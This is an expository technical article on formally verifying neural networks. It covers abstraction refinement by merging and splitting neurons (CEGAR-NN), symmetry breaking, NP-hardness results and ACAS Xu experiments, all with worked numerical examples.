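# Abstraction refinement and symmetry breaking in neural network verification

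## Verification queries and two ways to make them smaller

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, including untested ones. It grew out of program verification, which usually aims to show that a piece of code computes a function its author can write down. For most networks, nobody can write down that function. People train a network to decide whether a picture shows a cat because they can't specify the function themselves. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) therefore starts from partial requirements that an engineer can state exactly, instead of full correctness. For example, altering a few pixels must not change the label of a photograph, and a factory robot must stay below a speed limit.

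In the worst case, the computation that known methods need for such proofs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Two ideas older than neural network verification can reduce it. Abstraction refinement replaces the network with a simpler model, built so that a proof about the model also holds for the network, and restores detail only where a proof fails. Symmetry breaking looks for interchangeable cases, so that a solver needs to examine only one of them.

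### The verification query

A feedforward network passes numbers through a chain of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its biases, then Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ) for every hidden layer. The output layer does the same calculation without the ReLU.

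*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) represents a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The question is whether some input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q. By convention, Q is the negation of the desired property, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means the network is safe on the whole region that P describes. An answer of "satisfiable" (SAT) comes with a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

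P is usually a set of linear inequalities, and Q usually has the form y > c for a single output y and a constant c. Restricting Q this way loses little generality, because a few extra neurons can encode more complex conditions. Suppose the unwanted event is that output y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃. The sum of two added neurons, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), is a new output that is positive exactly when this happens.

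A very small network from the same paper shows why verification takes so much computation. It has one input x, two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Let P be −1 ≤ x ≤ 3. The requirement is that y never exceeds 4, so Q is y > 4. Each hidden neuron is either active (it passes on its input) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once both neurons' states are fixed, y is a linear function of x.

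| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs that fit | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 | x | 3 |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −2x | 2 |
| active | active | x = 0 | −x | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output does not exceed 4 in any of the four cases, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The property fails on the wider region −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, since x = −3 gives an output of 6. On the narrower region 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so only one case remains.

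A neuron is unstable if its input can be positive or negative within the region. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ cases. For 300 unstable neurons, this upper limit has 91 digits.

A solver need not check every combination of ReLU states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, so that it may temporarily violate a ReLU constraint and repair it later. Their solver splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. They often found that after splitting about a tenth of the neurons, the tightened bounds fixed the state of all the others. Branch-and-bound solvers, which arrange the splits in a tree and drop a branch once bounds settle it, benefit from the same effect.

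### Why the exponential is hard to avoid

Katz and colleagues also claimed that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but that a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem in the class NP, including thousands for which none is known. The claim is correct, but the first proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

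One half of the proof translates 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a network. The task in 3SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results, and Q then requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. But a network accepts any real number as input, including values such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it let other values through. They replaced it with one that uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

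The other half of the proof has to show that solutions are quick to check. Sälzer and Lange propose using a list of which ReLUs are active as the certificate, because a counterexample consists of real numbers and the original argument put no limit on how many digits they might need. Given that list, only a linear program is left, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have. But it stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the expanded version of the paper, adds that the hardness holds even if every activation is a ReLU. A simplification therefore has to reduce the number of neurons whose state is still undetermined.

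These are statements about the worst case, and they leave room for methods that do well on the networks people care about.

### Local robustness and the ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property, partly because it makes sense for any classifier. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. In the corresponding verification query, P restricts the input to the box of side 2δ centered at x, and Q is the condition that the network assigns a label other than the one it assigns to x.

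ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become a standard benchmark. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with neural networks that take up less than 3 MB. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a rounded value of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score marks the best action. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can test only a finite number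 of points in a continuous range of inputs.

The early results give a rough idea of how long verification took, although the timings come from a 2017 prototype and are now out of date. On eight easy queries with a limit of four hours each, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three quickly but ran out of time on all those that required case splits. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The properties that mattered for flight were harder. One requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, with about 1.5 million case splits and about 110 hours of computation; the other four runs timed out. They also found a real fault, an input on which one network disagreed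 with the lookup table.

In the robustness tests, proof time depended heavily on the size of the region. At one of five test points, the network was robust for every δ tested, and the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. Enlarging the box can add unstable neurons but never removes any. At another point, finding an adversarial input for δ = 0.05 took 24 seconds, while proving that none exists for δ = 0.025 took 609 seconds. A solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but it has to cover every case to prove that there are none.

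### Proof on a simpler model

A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe network as safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. The Reluplex procedure is both in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Other verifiers deliberately give up completeness by computing with approximate sets of values, so they sometimes end without a verdict.

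An approximation can yield a proof if it errs in one direction only. An over-approximation is a simplified model that allows everything the original can do, and perhaps more. For a query with Q of the form y > c, the simplified network N̄ only needs to satisfy N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x in the region. If N̄ never exceeds c there, then neither does N.

The reverse does not hold. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a network with two hidden neurons computes 34x for positive x, and an over-approximation with one hidden neuron computes 70x. The query is whether any input between 20 and 21 gives an output above 800. The original network's maximum is 714, so it is safe, but at x = 20 the simplified network gives 1,400 where the original gives 680. The input 20 is a spurious counterexample, meaning that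 it violates the property only in the simplified network. If the threshold were 1,500, the simplified network would be enough to prove the original safe, since its maximum on this range is 1,470.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, turns such failures into guidance. For networks the loop runs like this:

1. Build an over-approximation N̄ of the network N.
2. Run a verifier on ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩. If the answer is UNSAT, stop: N is safe.
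3. If the answer is SAT, feed the counterexample to N itself. If it violates the property there too, stop: N is unsafe.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Use it to decide which detail to restore in N̄, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is fast because it takes only one evaluation of the network. Step 2 is slow, so abstraction saves time only if a few runs on small models take less time in total than one run on the large model. In the example above they don't, because the first refinement already restores the original network, and the whole procedure takes longer than a direct check.

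The loop comes from model checking, the automatic exploration of every state that a circuit or program can reach. This exploration becomes difficult because the number of states grows rapidly as variables are added. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate the remedy with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The goal is to prove that the light always turns red again. If the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, and the model permits a light that stays on "go" forever. No real run of the controller matches this counterexample, so it is spurious, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

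Refinement predates 2000. Clarke and colleagues name Robert Kurshan's localization reduction as a forerunner. That method began with a few relevant components of a system and added more whenever a counterexample proved spurious. Clarke's group automated the choice of the first model and refined in finer steps. They proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so they used a fast heuristic. With it, they needed only three refinements to find a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two other versions of their model checker could not handle.

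According to Katz and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella first applied abstraction refinement to neural networks in 2010, replacing smooth activation functions with piecewise linear ones and refining the pieces after each spurious counterexample. Their method could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Elboher and colleagues simplify the network's structure by merging whole neurons, while other methods keep every neuron and put simple bounds around its activation.

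### Symmetry, orbits and symmetry breaking

Symmetry can shrink a problem without the error that abstraction introduces, and the clearest examples come from puzzles. *Breaking the Symmetries of Indistinguishable Objects* (Akgün, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the social golfers problem, which is to arrange golfers into groups over several weeks so that no two play together more than once. In a version small enough to solve by hand, four golfers A, B, C and D play in pairs for three weeks. Four people can be split into pairs in only three ways (AB and CD, AC and BD, AD and BC), and each may occur only once. That leaves six schedules, which differ only in the order of the weeks.

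A tournament planner would treat these six solutions as the same. Exchanging two weeks, or the names of two golfers throughout, turns one valid schedule into another. A transformation like this, which maps solutions to solutions, is called a symmetry. The symmetries of a problem form a group, which means that applying one after another gives a symmetry, each has an inverse that undoes it, and leaving everything unchanged is also a symmetry. The orbit of a schedule is the set of all schedules that the group can turn it into, and all six schedules here lie in one orbit.

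Symmetry breaking adds constraints that keep at least one member of each orbit and exclude redundant copies. "A plays with B in week 1 and with C in week 2" leaves exactly one schedule. "A plays with B in week 1" leaves two, so it removes fewer copies but is still valid. "B plays with C in week 1" is also valid alone, but combined with "A plays with B in week 1" it excludes all six schedules, and a solver would report that the tournament is impossible. Akgün and colleagues warn of this in a printing problem where two tables refer to the same interchangeable templates, so sorting each table separately may give a wrong result.

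*Symmetry Breaking Constraints* (Walsh, 2012) explains that in constraint programming, symmetry breaking is sound if it leaves at least one solution in each orbit and complete if it leaves at most one. The two words mean something different when applied to verifiers, but the meanings are linked because the solutions of a verification query are counterexamples. Constraints that remove a whole orbit of counterexamples could make an unsafe network pass as safe.

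Walsh points out that symmetry wastes effort mainly by making the solver repeatedly explore copies of parts of the search that contain no solution, and less by making it find the same solution many times. If the network is safe, no part of the search contains a solution. The possible savings are large. In one coding theory problem that Walsh reports, simple ordering constraints on the rows and columns of a table reduced about 181,000 solutions to six, one from each orbit. In another instance, with 441 orbits, the same constraints reduced more than 6.5 million solutions to 2,694. Removing every copy often takes more computation than it saves. Ten interchangeable values have 10!, or 3,628,800, symmetries, and deciding whether a candidate is the chosen representative of its orbit is NP-hard in general.

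The simplest symmetry of a network is a change to the input that leaves the output unchanged, and the network is then called invariant under that change. If the output weight 2 in the two-neuron network from the start of this section is changed to 1, the network computes |x|, which is invariant under replacing x with −x. Each orbit consists of x and −x, so a verifier needs to check only 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 to cover the region −3 ≤ x ≤ 3. Neither neuron is unstable on the smaller region, so the verifier checks one case instead of four, and its answer is exact.

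The weight 2 breaks the symmetry, since x = 3 gives 3 and x = −3 gives 6. A verifier can still treat the two inputs as alike if it uses the abstraction 2|x|, which is never smaller than the true output. This abstraction is enough to prove that the output stays below 7 on −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, but for the original query, whether y can exceed 4 on −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, it produces the spurious counterexample x = 3. Symmetry avoids the error that abstraction introduces and has to bound, but it applies only to things that have been shown to be exactly alike.

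## Merging neurons into a smaller network that bounds the original from above

Neurons in a trained network are rarely identical, so merging them to shrink the network usually introduces some error, and the method has to control the direction of that error. Elboher and colleagues proposed such a method in their abstraction framework, and Cohen and colleagues call it CEGAR-NN. It repeatedly merges two neurons into one so that the smaller network N̄ over-approximates the original network N, meaning that its output is never lower than N's.

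Engineers have many ways to shrink a network, such as deleting small weights or training a smaller network to imitate it. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) note in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* that these methods give no formal guarantee on the error they introduce, so a proof can't rely on them.

### Why arbitrary merging fails

Suppose a network has one input a between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons ReLU(3a) and ReLU(a), and the output y = ReLU(3a) − ReLU(a). On this range y = 2a, so the largest output is 2. If one neuron replaces both and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, that weight is 1 + (−1) = 0. The merged network then outputs 0 for every input, whatever the merged neuron's incoming weight. A verifier that checked only this network would conclude that y never exceeds 1, although a = 1 gives y = 2.

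The merge fails because raising the first neuron's value raises the output, while raising the second's lowers it. To keep the output from falling, the merged value would have to be at least as high as the first neuron's value and no higher than the second's.

Averaging the incoming weights can also fail to give an upper bound, even when both outgoing weights are positive. With two inputs a and b, the sum ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals |a − b|. The averaged incoming weights are both zero, so the merged network again outputs 0 everywhere.

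### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

Elboher and colleagues first rewrite the network so that every hidden neuron pushes the output in one direction only. The rewritten network is larger but computes exactly the same function. Each of its hidden neurons has two labels:

- A neuron is *pos* if its outgoing weights are all positive, and *neg* if they are all negative. Weights of zero, which stand for missing edges, don't count.
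- A neuron is *inc* if raising its value raises the network's output while the other neurons in its layer stay fixed. It is *dec* if lowering its value raises the output.

The paper's formal definition of inc requires a strict increase in the output, but the output can stay the same when a ReLU in a later layer is inactive. The construction guarantees a slightly weaker property, which is all the proof needs: raising an inc neuron or lowering a dec neuron never lowers the output.

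Most neurons in a trained network fit none of these labels, so the method splits them in two passes. The first pass replaces each hidden neuron with two copies. Both keep all the incoming weights, but one keeps only the positive outgoing weights and the other only the negative ones. Both copies compute the same value, so the next layer receives the same totals as before.

The second pass works backwards from the output, which is inc by definition. Once every neuron in a layer is labelled inc or dec, the pass splits each neuron in the layer before it again. One copy keeps the edges to inc neurons, and the other keeps the edges to dec neurons. Each copy's label depends on the sign of its outgoing weights and the label of the neurons they lead to.

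| Outgoing weights | Lead to | Effect of raising the neuron | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | inc neurons | raises inc neurons, so the output rises | pos, inc |
| positive | dec neurons | raises dec neurons, so the output falls | pos, dec |
| negative | inc neurons | lowers inc neurons, so the output falls | neg, dec |
| negative | dec neurons | lowers dec neurons, so the output rises | neg, inc |

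*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with outgoing weights 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. The scheme in the table splits it into three neurons: a pos/inc copy with the weight 2, a pos/dec copy with the weight 4 and a neg/dec copy with the weight −1. No neuron needs more than four copies, so the number of hidden neurons grows at most fourfold. An ACAS Xu network would go from 300 hidden neurons to at most 1,200. Neurons in the last hidden layer need no splitting, because each has only one outgoing edge.

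### The merge rule and its proof

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same labels. The new neuron gets its weights as follows:

- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old ones if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones.

Elboher and colleagues assume for simplicity that all biases are zero. Liu and colleagues treat a bias like an incoming weight, keeping the larger bias when merging two inc neurons and the smaller when merging two dec neurons. This works because a bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

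The paper states the inequality N̄(x) ≥ N(x) as a lemma and leaves out the proof for lack of space. For a pos/inc pair the proof is short. Let u₁, …, uₘ be the values that arrive from the previous layer, and assume that none of them is negative. Let v and w be the values of the two neurons, with incoming weights aₚ and bₚ, and let t be the value of the merged neuron:

v = ReLU(Σ aₚuₚ), w = ReLU(Σ bₚuₚ), t = ReLU(Σ max(aₚ, bₚ)·uₚ)

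1. Since uₚ is not negative, max(aₚ, bₚ)·uₚ is at least aₚuₚ, and also at least bₚuₚ. Adding these up over all p, and using the fact that ReLU never falls when its input rises, gives t ≥ v and t ≥ w.
2. Let c and d be the weights from the two neurons to some neuron in the next layer. That neuron used to receive cv + dw, and now receives (c + d)t = ct + dt. Because c and d are not negative, it receives at least as much as before.
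3. Every neuron whose input has changed is inc, because pos/inc neurons have edges only to inc neurons. Raising inc neurons cannot lower the output, so N̄(x) ≥ N(x).

The equation in step 2 means that the merged network outputs exactly what the original would output if v and w both had the value t. For inc neurons, t is at least as large as both values, and raising them cannot lower the output. For dec neurons, t is at most as large as both values because merging takes the minimum, and lowering them cannot lower the output.

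This argument doesn't use the pos and neg labels, so they are unnecessary. Liu and colleagues keep only inc and dec, which at most doubles the network instead of quadrupling it. Their example neuron becomes an inc copy with the weight 2 and a dec copy with the weights 4 and −1.

The sum, maximum and minimum of weights with the same sign also have that sign, so the merged neuron and the neurons before it keep their labels. Merging can therefore continue, and each further merge can only raise the output or leave it unchanged.

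The order of merges does not matter within a layer, but Liu and colleagues show that it does matter between neighboring layers. Suppose two inc neurons each have edges to two inc neurons in the next layer, with weights 1 and 3 from the first and 4 and 2 from the second. Merging both pairs leaves a single edge. If the earlier pair merges first, the edge's weight is max(1 + 4, 3 + 2) = 5. If the later pair merges first, it is max(1, 3) + max(4, 2) = 7. Both merged networks are safe, but the one with the smaller weight stays closer to the original.

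A safety verdict reached this way depends on both the merging code and the verifier, since a mistake in either could make an unsafe network pass. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by producing a separate proof that the smaller network over-approximates the original, though for a different scheme, which merges neurons with similar bounds.

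### Where the incoming values must not be negative

Step 1 fails if some uₚ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number makes the larger weight give the smaller product. This problem doesn't occur in hidden layers after the first, since they receive the nonnegative outputs of ReLUs. It can occur in the first hidden layer, which receives the raw inputs.

Elboher and colleagues state the lemma for every input x, but it fails on a network from their paper, the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) used to illustrate the verification query. Both neurons are pos/inc, and their incoming weights are 1 and −1. Merging them gives 3·ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −1, where the original gives 2. Elboher and colleagues do mention the missing condition in a later example, where they assume that the inputs are outputs of ReLUs. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification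 using Residual Reasoning*, use it explicitly in the proofs of two related lemmas.

The gap is easy to close. Manino and colleagues need the same condition for their own abstraction and describe three ways to meet it. The first is to add a layer in front that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x. This loses no information, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but it adds two ReLUs per input, which is a lot for a network that takes images as input. The second, which works if the inputs are bounded, is to rescale them so that they are non-negative. The third is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged.

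These remedies can differ in precision. On the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, the largest output of the two-neuron network is 3. With the extra layer, merging the two neurons gives 3|x|, whose maximum is 9. If the input is instead shifted to x + 1, which lies between 0 and 4, the constant moves into the biases and the merged network computes 3(x + 2), whose maximum is 15.

The same condition limits the choice of activation function. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) examines a related scheme that gives merged neurons intervals as weights. It is sound for ReLU but not for leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero. Liu and colleagues expect their version to work with any activation function that never decreases, including the sigmoid and tanh, though they tested neither. The proof above covers the sigmoid, whose values are always positive, but tanh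 can be negative, so it would first need a shift.

### Properties that involve several outputs

The labelling starts from a single output, so a property that compares several outputs must first become a condition on one number. An ACAS Xu network, for example, gives the lowest of its five scores to the best action. If y₂ is the lowest score at some input and must stay the lowest at nearby inputs, the property is violated when y₂ exceeds at least one of the other four scores. The earlier construction for two rival scores extends to four by adding a neuron ReLU(y₂ − yⱼ) for each rival yⱼ. The verifier then checks whether the sum z of these neurons can be positive.

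Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, and so is the difference between two scores. The extra neurons can therefore take their inputs directly from that layer, with the differences of the old weights as their own weights, and the old outputs can be removed. This avoids an apparent obstacle to merging the extra neurons, which is that the old outputs have no ReLU and can be negative. All four extra neurons have outgoing weight 1 to z, so they are pos/inc and can merge like any others.

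If the unwanted event requires two conditions at once, such as y₂ > y₁ and y₂ > y₃, the new output has to be the smaller of the two differences. Three neurons are enough for this:

z = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) − ReLU(y₁ − y₂) − ReLU(y₃ − y₁)

The first two terms add up to y₂ − y₁, and the third subtracts any amount by which this sum exceeds y₂ − y₃. Elboher and colleagues point out that the number of extra neurons is typically negligible compared with the size of the network.

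In the version with "or", z is a sum of ReLUs and cannot be negative. A proof on the merged network requires z to be exactly zero on the whole region, but this still leaves some room for error. If merging raises y₂ − y₁ from −50 to −10, the ReLU still outputs zero. The proof succeeds as long as the error stays smaller than the margin between the best score and its rivals.

### Three neurons merged into one

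A network with three hidden neurons, adapted from Elboher and colleagues, shows how much precision a merge can cost. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and every outgoing weight is 4:

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)
- y = 4v₁ + 4v₂ + 4v₃

All three neurons are pos/inc. Each is non-decreasing in x₁ and non-increasing in x₂, so the output is largest at (1, 0). There the neurons' values are 1, 4 and 2, and y is 28.

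Merging v₁ and v₂ gives a neuron with incoming weights max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1 and an outgoing weight of 8. Merging v₃ into it leaves the incoming weights unchanged and raises the outgoing weight to 12. The table compares all the possible merges. In each case the maximum is still at (1, 0).

| Merged neurons | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4v₁ + 4v₂ + 4v₃ | 28 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 8·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 4v₂ | 32 |
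| v₂ and v₃ | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4v₁ | 36 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4v₃ | 40 |
| all three | 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 |

The fully merged network is enough to prove that y never exceeds 50. It has two cases, while the original has up to eight because all three of its neurons are unstable on this region. If the threshold is 40 instead, the verifier returns a counterexample such as (1, 0), which is spurious because the merged network gives 48 there but the original gives 28. For every threshold from 28 up to, but not including, 48, the property holds but the fully merged network cannot prove it.

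The error can vary considerably between inputs. In a slightly larger example by Elboher, Cohen and Katz, merging two pairs of neurons raises the output from 9 to 16 at one input and from −6 to 6 at another.

### Merging to the limit

Two neurons in a layer can merge if they have the same labels, and there are only four combinations of labels. Merging until no such pair is left, which Elboher and colleagues call abstraction to saturation, therefore leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, so the 1,200 neurons of its rewritten version merge into at most 24. If neurons are labeled only inc or dec, the limit is two per layer.

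Such a small network can be too coarse to prove anything useful. Each incoming weight of a merged inc neuron is the largest in its group for that input, so the merged neuron can combine large weights that no single original neuron has together. Its outgoing weights, which are the sums of the group's outgoing weights, then multiply the resulting overestimate.

Elboher and colleagues also describe a more cautious procedure, indicator-guided abstraction. It starts with a set of sample inputs from the region, checks after every merge whether the property still holds for all of them, and stops merging as soon as it fails for one. At each step, it computes the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights for every candidate pair and merges the pair for which this difference is smallest.

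In the three-neuron network, the largest difference is 3 for v₁ and v₂, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 1 for v₁ and v₃. The procedure therefore merges v₁ and v₃ first, which raises the maximum least, as the table shows. With a threshold of 40 and a sample input of (1, 0), the output is 32 after the first merge, so merging continues. It stops when the second merge raises the output to 48. The samples affect only how far merging goes, so a poor choice of samples cannot make the result unsound.

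The merge rule uses only the network's weights, not the region P, so the same merged network is valid for every region in which the inputs to the merged layers are non-negative. Manino and colleagues call this a global abstraction and found that its bounds tend to be very loose. CEGAR-NN records which original neurons each merged neuron represents so that it can split merged neurons when a counterexample turns out to be spurious.

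## Splitting merged neurons after a spurious counterexample

CEGAR-NN records its merges by partitioning the rewritten network's hidden neurons into groups, each containing only neurons from the same layer with the same labels. Each group starts with one neuron, and each merge joins two groups. Refinement, as Elboher and colleagues define it, splits one group in two and recomputes the weights of the affected edges from the original network.

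A refined network is a merged network with finer groups of neurons. It doesn't need a separate soundness proof, because any sequence of permitted merges gives an over-approximation of the original network.

### Why a split should only tighten the bound

Let N̄ be the merged network before a split and N̄′ the network after it. Elboher and colleagues state that N̄(x) ≥ N̄′(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. N̄′(x) ≥ N(x) holds because N̄′ is also a result of merging. They argue that N̄(x) ≥ N̄′(x) because merging the two new groups again turns N̄′ back into N̄, and a merge never lowers the output. An upper bound that holds for N̄ therefore also holds for N̄′, so a split cannot create new spurious counterexamples.

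This argument assumes that the partition alone determines the merged network, but the order of merges between neighboring layers also matters. A small extension of the example by Liu and colleagues, in which two pairs of inc neurons in neighboring layers merge, produces a split that raises the output. Suppose that at some input both neurons of the earlier pair, and the neuron that replaces them, have the value 1. In the original network, each neuron of the later pair then receives 5 (1 + 4 for one, 3 + 2 for the other), and merging the earlier pair first preserves this value. If refinement separates the earlier pair but leaves the later pair merged, the two edges into the merged later neuron get the weights max(1, 3) = 3 and max(4, 2) = 4, so that neuron receives 7. The new network is still an over-approximation, so a proof on it would be valid, but its bound is looser than before the split.

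Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by undoing a merge only if no other merge depends on it. In their paper on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues assume that refinement undoes the merges in reverse order. Computing the weights as if the later layers had always merged first would also work. The weight from a group U to a group V of inc neurons is then the sum, over the members of U, of each member's largest weight to any neuron in V. Splitting V cannot raise these maxima. Splitting U divides the sum between two neurons whose values are no further from the original than before. However, the initial abstraction is coarser, since the edge in the example begins with weight 7 instead of 5.

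### Why the loop ends

CEGAR-NN does all its merging before the first run of the verifier, and afterwards it only splits. Each split adds one group. If the rewritten network has n hidden neurons and the merged network starts with g, then after at most n − g splits every group has one member again. The network then computes the same function as the original, so any counterexample to it is real. For an ACAS Xu network with 1,200 neurons after rewriting and 24 after merging, the limit is 1,176 splits. The loop is guaranteed to terminate only if the verifier also finishes every run.

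The argument holds even if a split doesn't remove the current counterexample. Elboher and colleagues point out that a single split may not be enough to remove it, in which case the verifier can return the same input again.

This guarantee is weak in practice because the last network in the sequence is the rewritten one, which can have four times as many hidden neurons as the network the user wanted to check.

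### Choosing which neuron to split off

The spurious counterexample x helps to decide which group to divide. CEGAR-NN evaluates the original and the merged network at x and gives every original neuron v that belongs to a merged neuron v̄ a score:

score(v) = maxₚ |w(p, v) − w̄(p̄, v̄)| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|

Here p runs over the neurons in the previous layer, p̄ is the neuron that represents p in the merged network, and w and w̄ are the weights in the original and merged networks. The first factor measures how much merging changed the weights of v, and the second measures how much it changed the value of v at this input. CEGAR-NN splits off the neuron with the highest score and leaves the rest of its group merged.

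In the three-neuron network used to illustrate merging, the task was to prove that y never exceeds 40. With all three neurons merged, the spurious counterexample (1, 0) gives y = 48. The merged neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1, and its value at (1, 0) is 4.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Largest weight difference | Value at (1, 0) | Value difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 and −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
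| v₂ | 4 and −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ | 2 and −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The procedure splits off v₁ and keeps v₂ and v₃ merged. The new network computes 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Its maximum, again at (1, 0), is 4 + 32 = 36, so the verifier's second run proves the property on a network with two hidden neurons.

Choosing by score does not always give the best split. Neuron v₂ scores zero because the merged neuron has exactly the same weights, but those weights make the merged neuron a bad match for v₁ and v₃. Suppose the threshold is 34. Splitting off v₁ leaves a maximum of 36, so (1, 0) is still a spurious counterexample, and a second split is needed, which separates v₃ from v₂ and restores the original network. Splitting off v₂ first would have lowered the maximum to 32 and settled the query in one step.

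The formula also leaves out the outgoing weights, so a neuron that hardly affects the output can rank first. If the previous layer is also merged, w̄ is a sum over a group of edges while w is the weight of a single edge, so the difference partly reflects the size of the group. None of this affects soundness, because a bad choice only slows verification.

### The 2020 experiments

Elboher and colleagues ran the loop on top of Marabou, a sound and complete verifier built around the Reluplex procedure, and compared it with Marabou alone. They limited each run to 20 hours. They presented the experiments in 2020, so the timings reflect the software of that period.

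The first set of 90 queries checks two ACAS Xu safety properties on each of the 45 networks. The second set has 900 robustness queries, covering 20 input points per network with δ = 0.1. Elboher and colleagues picked points at which the best advisory had a much lower score than the runner-up, and checked only whether the runner-up could overtake it nearby. This is weaker than full local robustness, because one of the other three advisories might overtake both.

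| | 90 safety queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average final network (original: 310 nodes) | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The medians cover only the queries that both programs solved. On the safety queries, abstraction reduced the median runtime from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes and solved 23 more queries. On the robustness queries, it was typically far faster but solved 88 fewer queries.

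### Larger networks that were easier to verify

The method ends with 385 nodes on average, while the original network had 310. The comparison is a little misleading, because merging starts from the larger, rewritten network. Merged to the limit, an ACAS Xu network has about 30 nodes, including its inputs and output, so the loop must have made roughly 355 splits on an average solved query. The robustness queries needed only about 75 splits. Their regions are small boxes around points chosen for a wide gap between the two best scores, and a wide gap leaves room for a lot of merging error.

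Elboher and colleagues presume that the larger networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged. The rewriting may also explain it. Copies of a neuron have the same incoming weights, so unmerged copies are active or inactive together, and four copies create no more cases than one.

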